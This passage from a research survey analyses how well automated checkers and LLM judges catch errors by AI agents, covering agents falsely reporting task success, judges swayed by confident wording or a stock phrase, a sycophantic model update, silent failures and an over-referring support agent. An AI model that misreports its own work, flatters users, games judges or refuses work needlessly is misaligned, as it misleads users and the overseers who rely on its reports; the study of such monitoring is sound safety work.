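Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it read the conversation without the agent's last message. With that message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full description of the task, so missing information about what the customer wanted does not explain the poor result.

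The judges' scores depended on how confident the agent sounded. Three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs whose last message claimed success than to runs whose last message admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the run. They therefore gave higher failure scores to an agent that honestly admitted failure than to one that falsely claimed to have finished.

Simple classifiers did better. One kind counts words and pairs of words in the run and learns from labelled examples which of them tend to accompany false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, these classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.85. Their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in about 20% to 25% of cases.

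In the better-known result, each method could flag 10% of runs, and the classifier caught 72% of false successes while the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is not quite fair, because false successes made up 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the judge's. These shares come from multiplying the flagged share by the precision (the share of alarms that are real) and dividing by the share caught. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes.

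False alarm rates allow a better comparison because they do not depend on the mix. By the same arithmetic, the classifier caught 72% with a false alarm rate of 5%, and the judge caught 13% with a false alarm rate of 8%. When each flagged 20% of runs, the classifier caught 89% with a false alarm rate of 15%, and the judge caught 25% with a false alarm rate of 16%. The classifier's advantage is therefore real, at least on tasks like those it learned from.

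On AppWorld, the judges scored at most 0.54 and the classifier scored 0.95 at distinguishing false successes from honest failures. A high score on this task shows only that the classifier can tell whether a failed agent admitted failure, which the agent's report already reveals. The scores do not measure how well the judges or the classifier distinguish false successes from true ones.

### Accuracy, agreement and AUROC are not coverage

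Studies of model judges often report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

accuracy = e × DC + (1 − e) × (1 − false alarm rate)

When errors are rare, e is small and the first term has little effect. The table compares four possible checkers for the refund component described earlier, which makes 9,700 decisions, 500 of them wrong.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct decisions flagged | Accuracy | DC |
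|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 92 | 94.9% | 20% |
| The shop's checker | 350 | 460 | 93.7% | 70% |
| Strict judge | 450 | 552 | 93.8% | 90% |

The lenient judge has the highest accuracy but misses 400 of the 500 errors. A team that chose its checker by accuracy would prefer no checker to one that catches 90% of errors.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. It doesn't depend on how rare errors are, but it doesn't show the two shares separately. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and language model on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or failure and discussed any disagreement. The paper's "recall" is the share of successes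 that a judge recognises, so subtracting it from twice the balanced accuracy gives DC.

Two of the judges each had a balanced accuracy of 79%. One, based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, caught 60% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 2% of successful ones. The other, based on GPT-5-mini, caught 94% of failed runs but wrongly rejected 36% of successful ones. If only 5% of runs had failed, instead of nearly half, the first judge would have been 96% accurate and the second 65%.

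Agreement with human reviewers, like accuracy, can be high simply because most errors are absent. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and two people marked which kinds of error occurred in agent runs. The model agreed with the people on 88% of the decisions, but most decisions were that a given error was absent. Its F1 score for identifying errors, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.61. The two people agreed slightly less with each other, at 87% and an F1 of 0.55, so the labels were uncertain too.

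AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, whereas a working checker uses one. If the suspicion scores of correct and wrong outputs follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a DC of 38% with 5% false alarms, or 69% with 20%. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to 71% with 5% false alarms. Advani reports a similar figure, 72%, for the classifier, which scored 0.94 when the training and test data could contain the same tasks. On new tasks, its coverage at that false alarm rate may be nearer 40%.

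Recall is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a small language model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model could not detect them. Its recall on these faults was still 34% to 76%, because it flagged the same share of the original runs. When Mohammadi gave the same model all the steps and told it to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

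The false alarm rate cannot be calculated from precision and recall without knowing how common errors are. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a judge checked 224 runs of industrial agents for invented information, and a person labelled the same runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had 92% recall and 80% precision. Its false alarm rate would be 23% if half of the runs contained invented information, but 6% if a fifth did.

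Some datasets cannot be used to calculate DC. For *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This saved them much time but left errors in the other runs uncounted.

### How many errors model judges find

Tests in 2024 usually found that language models caught very few of the errors in model responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) summarises work by Kamoi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Claude caught real errors far less often than people did, and that sampling several answers from the same judge did not help. Those models are now old. In later measurements, judges caught between 13% and 94% of errors, depending on the judge and the kind of error.

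| Task | Reference label | Judge | DC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | Human reviewers | Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 4% |
| Phone tasks | Human reviewers | GPT-5-mini, checking sub-goals | 94% | 36% |
| Phone tasks | Human reviewers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 2% |
| Steps in olympiad proofs | Mathematicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Steps in olympiad proofs | Mathematicians | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% |
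| Steps in olympiad proofs | Mathematicians | GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Answers to MATH-500 problems | Known answers | A language model | 66% | 16% |
| False success in customer service | Database state and last message | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 8% |

The proof results come from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The DC figures are calculated from the paper's arithmetic and harmonic means of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. The means determine the two values but not which value belongs to which rate. Other results in the paper show this for Gemini and the weaker judges. For GPT-5, which had the best averages, the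 means alone fit either a DC of 79% with 6% false alarms or a DC of 94% with 21%.

Weak judges erred by accepting nearly every step. A typical mistake was to accept a general claim that the proof had established for only one case. Pandit and colleagues also counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge had several chances to notice the same problem. Diagnostic coverage per proof would therefore differ from coverage per step.

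Stronger models' errors were harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues had found with easier problems. Judges caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble catching Gemini's mistakes, so Gemini was worse at checking its own work than other models' work.

Letting a judge reason for longer helped considerably, but taking a majority vote over several quick judgements did not. The model in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, which gives each error its own probability of getting past the judge, may explain why. Suppose the judge accepts half of a component's errors 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. One judgement catches 50% of the errors. A majority of three also catches 50%, because voting raises the catch rate for the first half and lowers it equally for the second. Raising an alarm whenever any of the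 three judgements is negative would catch 64%, but would also produce more false alarms. If every error had the same 50% chance of getting past each judgement, that rule would catch 87.5%.

Different models can miss the same failures. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, these included 18 failed runs that the methods accepted as successes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they included 71 such runs, 17 of which were among the 18. Wang and colleagues think these shared cases may be ambiguous. But if the human labels are right, adding the Qwen judges would have exposed almost none of the failures that the GPT judges most consistently missed.

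Both judges often accepted a screen that looked right. The Qwen judges also tended to overlook a condition in the task, such as that a car park be the *nearest* one, or to accept partly finished work. Judges can be similarly superficial when they grade mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15%.

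The best judges have clearly improved since 2024, and the newest models may do better than those in the table. But detection rates vary too widely for one figure to describe language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 13% of false successes on tau2-bench, while the most accurate judge of phone tasks, based on Gemini 3 Flash, caught 85% of failures. The phone judge also raised fewer false alarms, so a stricter alarm threshold does not explain Sonnet's lower rate. The tests differed in both the models and the errors, since every false success is a failure that the agent presented as finished work.

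### When the reference label misses errors too

Each DC above counts only the errors that the reference label reveals. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of code error that the usual label, passing the tests, does not reveal. Seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, wrote or repaired security-sensitive Python code and produced 1,030 usable results.

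In one task, an agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. The agent added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

Bai and colleagues searched for such cases with a security scanner and a scoring rule for risky combinations, such as user input near a command that executes it. These flagged 252 outputs that had passed the functional tests. One of the researchers reviewed all 252 and confirmed 170 as insecure, which is 16.5% of all results. Of those 170, 39 had a partial defence.

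The 170 insecure outputs are a minimum because nobody reviewed the outputs that the scan did not flag. At most 778 outputs passed the tests without being flagged. If a tenth of those were insecure, the scan would have caught 170 of 248, or 69%. If a third were insecure, it would have caught 40%. The review was also uncertain, since a second researcher gave the same verdict in 28 of 35 cases.

On 26 tasks, three or more of the seven systems left the same type of weakness in the code. These cases make up 107 of the 170 confirmed failures. The systems organised their agents differently but shared one language model and nearly identical prompts, so comparing their outputs would have been a weak check.

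Several of the systems included an agent that reviewed the code, and Bai and colleagues found that these reviewers rarely flagged the weakness. The reviewers' DC cannot be calculated from this finding, because the study counted only weaknesses that survived into the final code. The 170 therefore exclude any that a reviewer caught and the system then repaired. Even a reviewer that caught nine weaknesses in ten would appear to have missed nearly all of those that remained.

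The database label in tau2-bench has a similar gap because it checks only the final state of the database, not the steps the agent took. Advani cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that, in the earlier tau-bench, 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes had broken a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. If a checker correctly flagged such runs, the benchmark would count them as false alarms.

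## Evidence from systems in use

A test on labelled errors covers only the checker's verdict. In a working system, the verdict also has to reach a person or program that can stop the wrong output. *Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026, shows how a company can have a checker that comments on errors and still let all of them through.

### An ordering agent whose gate ignored its judge

The agent in *Catching One in Five* takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms. The agent was already deployed, but the study's conversations came from a scenario generator, which picked a situation (such as a cancellation or a strict diet), a language (English or Mandarin) and a length of five to nine customer messages.

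A language-model judge marked each conversation as a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate determined whether the conversation passed overall. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls, and their findings served as the reference labels.

| Conversations | Problems that reviewers confirmed | Caught automatically | Share caught (95% interval) |
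|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers 166 to 196 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 | 22% (6% to 55%) |
| Numbers 166 to 265 | 23 distinct defects | 0 | 0% (0% to 14%) |

The two catches in the top row probably came from a log of the judge's low scores, although the paper attributes them to the gate. The 31 conversations in that row are also part of the larger batch of 100, and the gate passed all 100. Both percentages are based on counts of kinds of problem, so neither is a diagnostic coverage (DC) per conversation.

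The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, and did not use the judge's scores. The result of 0 out of 23 follows from this design, and a larger sample would have narrowed the interval without changing the result.

The judge's notes recorded problems that the gate ignored. The judge wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer with a full cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy, but the judge filed this case under brand voice too.

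The gate passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

*Catching One in Five* concludes that the judge often detects the defect, but that the scoring and the gate then discard the observation. The evidence for the gate is conclusive. The evidence for the judge is weaker because nobody compared its notes with human verdicts. In a separate exercise, two people labelled 80 of the generated conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations (20%). The judge had written notes on 57% of the 220 conversations.

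If the two samples are comparable, at least 65% of the notes were about conversations in which neither person found a defect. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would then have stopped at least 46% of the good ones. The company would have to make the notes more accurate as well as connect them to the gate.

### From noticing an error to stopping it

DC should therefore describe the whole path from the error to the action that prevents harm. If the path has three steps, then

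DC = P(checker notices) × P(alarm goes out, given that the checker notices) × P(someone acts in time, given the alarm)

Suppose a checker notices 80% of errors, the software sends an alarm for 90% of those, and employees act in time on 75% of the alarms. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the product of the three rates, 54%. The ordering agent's software never sent an alarm for the errors its checker noticed, so DC would have been zero even with a perfect checker. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the agents that reported a count after a failed check failed at the last step, acting on the alarm.

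People can also fail to act on a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

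OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, recognised the problem within two days and began restoring the old version on 28 April. At the time, it used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. The company has since committed to blocking launches over such problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The testers' warning was vague, and blocking every launch that drew such a warning would also block some good models.

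### Why a correction cannot rescue a silent gate

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of wrong outputs, e, from the share that a checker flags, r, and the checker's sensitivity, Se, and specificity, Sp:

e = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

When the gate flags nothing, r is zero and the numerator is Sp − 1, which cannot be positive. For any checker better than chance, the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less. But reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in the conversations that the ordering agent's gate passed.

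The gate accepted every conversation, good or bad, so Se was 0 and Sp was 1. With these values the formula becomes 0 / 0, and any true error rate fits the data. The gate would have flagged nothing even if 90% of the conversations had contained a mistaken order.

When a working gate flags nothing, that is still evidence about how many conversations are bad. Suppose a company knows that its gate flags 20% of bad conversations and no good ones. If the gate flags none of 100 independent conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the gate flags less than 3% of all conversations, and so that fewer than 15% are bad (3% / 0.2). But the company can know the 20% figure only if people have labelled some conversations by hand.

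### Twenty-two silent failures in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and research digests. Wu designed, owns and operates the system. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks.

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or a daily report had not arrived.

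Some failures produced fluent text. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error message was stored where the next job expected research notes. The language model read it and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis as an ordinary digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The main repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate output stream, so that they could no longer be mistaken for data.

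Wu also went back over the first 15 incidents and asked what the automatic checks could have done.

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would the existing checks have prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did they lack any category for this kind of failure? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block a repeat, at least in large part? | 13 of 15 |

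The study included only incidents that reached the live system and stayed silent there, so it excluded any failure that the checks had prevented. The zero therefore does not show that the checks were useless. The 13 out of 15 is Wu's judgement about known failures and does not estimate how many new kinds the checks would catch. It does support a modest use for such checks, which is to stop known failures from recurring.

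### Breaking the system to test its guards

A guard that never raises an alarm may be monitoring a healthy system, or it may not be working. To tell the two apart, Wu introduces the fault that a new guard should detect, confirms that the guard fires, and then removes the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation.

Sabotage tests exposed 67 checks that had passed for months without testing anything. Their code was in one field of a configuration file, but the program that ran the checks read a differently named field, found it empty and reported success. Wu discovered this when a new check still passed after the sabotage. Other checks searched the system for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

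A useful sabotage test checks whether the alarm reaches the person who should receive it. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant, three alarms failed. A night-time filter silenced one, a monitor wrote a warning to a log without sending it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was running. Tests that ended when the software registered a problem could have missed all three faults. For the ordering agent, planting one order without the customer's confirmation would have revealed that the gate did not read the judge's scores.

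Like other fault injection, sabotage does not show what share of natural faults a guard catches. Wu also ran 16 destructive scenarios, 10 replaying known incidents and 6 probing suspected gaps. The system detected all 16, but only after Wu had added guards for gaps that the scenarios exposed. This result shows that the repairs worked, but it can't be used to estimate coverage of new faults.

A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), tested an automatic observer intended to find plausible but false output before a person does. The observer had passed its sabotage tests. In 12 days of live use it raised no alarms, so false alarms were not a problem during the trial. Nobody found a failure that it should have caught, so its live coverage is again undefined (0 / 0).

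### Failures that nobody has found

Each of the two June 2026 studies covers a single system, and people close to the system judged what counted as a failure. Wu classified the incidents with the AI assistant that had helped build and operate the software, and no independent rater took part. For the ordering agent, the result of 0 out of 23 comes from one analyst's review. In the later exercise with two people, one of them found only 9 of the 16 defective conversations, which shows how much a single reader can miss.

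The more serious limit is that a study can count only the failures that somebody eventually found. The invented figures below show the effect for a system that makes 100 dangerous errors in eight weeks.

| What happened to the error | Errors | Average time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The checker caught it at once | 40 | 0 days |
| A person found it later | 30 | 10 days |
| Nobody has found it yet | 30 | 40 days so far |

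The true DC is 40%, but the operator knows of only 70 errors and so calculates 40 / 70, or 57%. The refund shop overestimated its DC in the same way when it counted only the missed errors that customers reported.

The same omission makes detection look faster than it is. The operator sees only the missed errors that were later found, which lasted 10 days on average. Including the errors that are still hidden, the average is 25 days so far and is still rising. The errors that last longest are the most likely to remain hidden when the study ends.

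Wu's study also left out failures that were obvious or that the checks caught immediately, which would be the 40 errors in the top row. This omission biases the results in the opposite direction, making the automatic checks look worse than they are. Because errors are missing from both ends of the table, the assistant's DC can't be calculated from the 22 incidents. The ordering study is less exposed to either problem because its reviewers read the transcripts whether or not the gate had flagged them.

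### What providers and incident databases record

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyses Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors found the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in generative AI services and 3.8% of those they raised in other cloud services.

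The monitors' coverage of recorded incidents was therefore at most 62%, and their coverage of wrong answers was probably much lower. One typical monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but a call that returns a fluent wrong answer doesn't count as failed. Among severe incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, and users often reported these. The records are now old, and nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

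Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes.

| Change | Time from release to reversal or repair |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 4 days |

The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss of quality. The other two changes caused unexpected damage. The bug got past human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. The instruction caused no decline in the evaluations before release, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credits users' reports with leading it to the problems, but such reports cannot reveal a decline that users don't notice.

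Privacy rules can make hidden errors harder to find. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's September 2025 account of three earlier bugs, which explains that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A random audit of passed outputs needs those conversations, so a provider with such rules has to ask users for consent or find another way to sample them.

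Public databases collect incidents from many companies, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. A semantic error that nobody notices doesn't pass the first filter. If each filter passed half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

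The number of database entries can also be far lower than the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Databases of AI agent incidents have the same limits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) selected 695 incidents from two public collections. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues catalogued 487 events. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of these records, and actual harm occurred in 24% of those, but Kumar, HN and colleagues warn that this share reflects how the records were collected and does not measure the risk of using agents. Testers can use such collections to find faults to inject, but they cannot calculate DC from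 them, because the collections leave out most of the errors that nobody caught and seldom record which checks were in place.

### Audits of live notes and conversations

An audit can avoid this selection by examining outputs that nobody has complained about. Early examples come from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, invented content and other errors. The safety data in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* came from clinicians' random audits of their own notes.

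These ratings help show how often drafts contain errors that physicians notice. But the physician who rates the draft is also the one checking it for errors. If that physician overlooks an invented symptom, the note counts as correct, so the physician's measured coverage is 100% whatever the true figure. *From authoring to editing* points out that the published evidence does not establish whether clinicians catch the errors. A second clinician could measure this by comparing consultation recordings with the drafts and the signed notes, and counting how many of the drafts' errors the first clinician removed.

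*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an audit of unflagged outputs. It describes a customer-service agent for food delivery in seven regions. A language model screens conversations for signs of error. The system then inspects the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and a sample that scored low or came from rare situations. The reported error rate is confirmed errors divided by all conversations, including those that were not inspected, so *CARE* describes it as a lower bound.

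Suppose the system screens 10,000 conversations and inspects the 400 most suspicious, of which 200 contain errors. It also inspects a random 100 of the other 9,600 and finds two errors. The reported rate would be 202 / 10,000, or 2%. Scaling up the random sample, as in the refund shop's audit, gives a rough total of 392 errors, or 3.9%. The screening model's coverage would then be about 51% (200 / 392). Jiang and colleagues have not yet calibrated their error rate against human labels.

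The agent's rate of confirmed errors on a fixed set of 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training. The inspection method used to find these errors had also selected the failures used for training, though from different conversations. Training may therefore have removed errors that the method finds and left those it misses. Customer satisfaction with the agent also rose, from 4.6 percentage points below that of the model it was replacing to about the same level, which suggests the improvement was at least partly real.

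Another version had an even lower error rate, 1.88%, because it handed conversations to a human at the first turn, but it completed only 15.1% of the simulated tasks. This example shows how needless referrals can make a component look safer.

The largest set of human verdicts comes from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which reports on a deployed customer-support agent. Reviewers recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12%. This error rate does not measure a checker's coverage, but the operator could estimate that coverage to within about two percentage points by running the checker on the same consultations. The estimate would require that the errors were independent, and that the reviewers had chosen consultations at random and found nearly all the errors in them.

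## How long errors stay undetected

The silent failures in Wu's personal assistant lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. If diagnostic coverage (DC) has no deadline, an alarm after two months counts the same as one after an hour, although only the earlier alarm might stop a wrong payment in time.

### From fault to safe state

Suppose the refund shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the component's prompt.

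| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The new policy takes effect, and the prompt still says 30 days | Fault |
| 12 March, 10:00 | The component approves a refund for shoes bought 20 days earlier | Error |
| 12 March, 10:02 | The checker flags the decision | Alarm |
| 12 March, 10:20 | An employee cancels the payment | Response |
| 12 March, 10:21 | The bank confirms that no money has left | Safe state |

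Arlat and colleagues distinguish two delays. Fault dormancy is the time from the fault to the error, here 11 days. Detection latency is the time from the error to the alarm, here two minutes. Dormancy doesn't measure the checker's performance, because the checker had no wrong decision to catch until 12 March. Safety depends on whether the money would have left during the full 21 minutes from the error to the safe state.

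Steps are often a better measure of an agent's detection latency than time. The harm depends on what the agent does after the error, and a hundred steps may take a minute or a day.

### When late detection earns no credit

IEC 61508 limits how long a fault can go undetected when a safety function is in frequent or continuous use and depends on a single channel. In the final draft of the first edition's Part 2, IEC (1999) requires the interval between diagnostic tests, plus the time needed to reach a safe state, to be shorter than the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the equipment or its controls to the harmful event that follows if the safety function does not act. Brown (2000) explains in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* that a single-channel system has no redundancy, so its diagnostics must find a fault early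 enough to shut the process down before harm occurs.

The rule uses the whole test interval because a fault may arise just after a test. Suppose the hospital's nurses never give a dose within two hours of a change to the medication record. If a program compares records with discharge letters every hour and a pharmacist corrects any error within half an hour, an error lasts at most 1.5 hours, which meets the two-hour deadline. If the comparison runs only nightly, an error can last 24.5 hours, which is too long.

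According to exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions*, the 2010 edition of the standard also has a rule that gives diagnostics full credit if they run at least 100 times as often as demands arrive and a detected failure triggers an automatic shutdown. The rule gives no credit to diagnostics that run less often.

A short calculation shows what the factor of 100 achieves. A fault that arises between two tests does harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. If the fault is equally likely to arise at any moment, and demands arrive at random with an average of r per test interval, the chance that the test comes first is

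(1 − e⁻ʳ) / r

With 100 tests per demand, the chance of detecting an error before the next demand is 99.5%. With two tests per demand, it is 79%. exida similarly reports a 78% credit for diagnostics that run twice as often as demands. It considers the requirement to test 100 times as often as demands occur excessive, but has to enforce it as a certification body.

The refund checker runs once per demand, so it can never reach a factor of 100. The deadline is the more suitable condition because the component's errors appear only with a demand, whereas the factor-of-100 rule is meant for faults that a test can find between demands.

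The condition is much weaker for functions needed once a year or less. Diagnostics receive credit if the test interval plus the repair time is shorter than the restoration time assumed in the failure calculation. exida's *Frequently Asked Question* points out that restoration time includes detection time by definition, so diagnostics always meet this condition. Slow diagnostics still raise the calculated probability of failure because they lengthen the restoration time.

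### Half the test interval, and a nightly audit

A dangerous failure that the diagnostics miss stays undetected until the next proof test. Suppose tests take place every T hours and find every failure. A failure that begins u hours after a test stays undetected for T − u hours. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment between tests, it stays undetected for T/2 hours on average.

The usual approximation for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) follows from the same assumption. With a constant rate λDU of dangerous undetected failures, the probability that the component has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λDU × t). This is close to λDU × t when the failure rate is low. The average over the whole interval is

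PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λDU × t dt = λDU × T / 2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, limits the formula to cases where demands arrive at most once a year and at most twice as often as proof tests. The repair time must also be short compared with T.

Suppose the hospital keeps 2,000 medication records, the component makes four dangerous errors in them each day, and a nightly audit finds and corrects every one. Each record goes wrong at a rate of 0.002 per day, and T is one day, so the formula gives 0.001. An average of two records are wrong at any time, and a nurse who opens a random record at a random moment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading a wrong dose.

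Most of the errors still reach a nurse. If nurses read each record three times a day at random times, r is 3, and the audit corrects only 32% of errors before a nurse reads them. The other 68% amount to nearly three wrong records a day. The factor of 100 would allow full credit only for records that somebody reads at most once in 100 days.

The hospital should therefore count the nightly audit as a proof test rather than a diagnostic, even if a program runs it. *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test*, a guide by the consultancy Risknowlogy, likewise classifies a partial valve test that software starts once a month as a proof test, because it runs too rarely to be a diagnostic.

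The 12-hour average is also based on the assumption that errors occur evenly around the clock. If letters arrive only between 9:00 and 17:00, errors are on average 11 hours old at a midnight audit and five hours old at an 18:00 audit.

An audit that misses some errors is a bigger problem. In the formula that The 61508 Association gives for imperfect proof tests, failures that the regular test cannot find wait for a more thorough one at a longer interval. If the regular test takes place every T₁ and finds a share p of failures, and the thorough one takes place every T₂, then

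average wait = p × T₁/2 + (1 − p) × T₂/2

If a nightly audit can find 70% of errors and a full review every 90 days finds the rest, an error stays undetected for about 14 days on average. Running the audit twice a day would shorten this by only four hours, but a nightly audit that found 90% of errors would reduce it to five days.

### Coverage within a time limit

Time-limited coverage, C(τ), combines coverage and latency in one function:

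C(τ) = dangerous failures detected within τ / all dangerous failures

This is the C(t) that Arlat and colleagues estimated by fault injection. It rises with τ but may never reach 100%, because some failures are never detected. Its final value, C(∞), is DC without a deadline.

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers handles 10,000 invoices and makes 200 dangerous errors, such as copying the wrong bank account number. Each affected payment goes out 12 steps after the error, and nobody can reverse it once it is sent. Cancelling a payment before then takes two steps, so the alarm has to come within ten steps of the error.

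| Steps since the error | Errors caught so far | C(τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20% |
| 5 | 70 | 35% |
| 10 | 90 | 45% |
| 50 | 140 | 70% |
| No limit | 160 | 80% |

The checker eventually catches 80% of errors but only 45% in time. The residual dangerous failure rate is therefore 110 / 10,000, or 1.1%, rather than the 0.4% that the 80% figure implies. The 70 late alarms may help the company limit the damage but cannot prevent it. Holding each payment for another 40 steps would let the same checker catch 70% of errors in time.

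Latency usually matters less in hardware because a second fault seldom arrives while the system is handling the first. Arlat and colleagues approximate the effect by

effective coverage ≈ C(∞) × (1 − λ* × m)

where λ* is the rate of second faults and m is the average delay for the failures that the system does detect. If a second fault arrives once in 10,000 hours and detection takes one second, the loss is less than one part in ten million. For an agent, the corresponding event is an irreversible action. If one occurs every 20 steps on average and detection takes five steps, a coverage of 80% falls to about 60%.

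Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, confirm that latency can greatly affect dependability. They also found that the shape of the latency distribution has little effect when eventual coverage is high, and proposed a simple exponential model:

C(τ) = C(∞) × (1 − e^(−τ/m))

Checkers of language models often have much lower eventual coverage, so measuring the curve is safer than assuming it is exponential. For the invoice checker, an exponential curve with the correct values at ten steps and at the end would give a coverage of 6% after one step, but the actual coverage is 20%.

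### Finding the step where the error began

Calculating DC requires only a right-or-wrong label for each output, but measuring latency also requires knowing when the error began. The experimenter knows this in a fault injection experiment, but for natural errors somebody has to find the starting point in a record of dozens or hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require considerable expertise.

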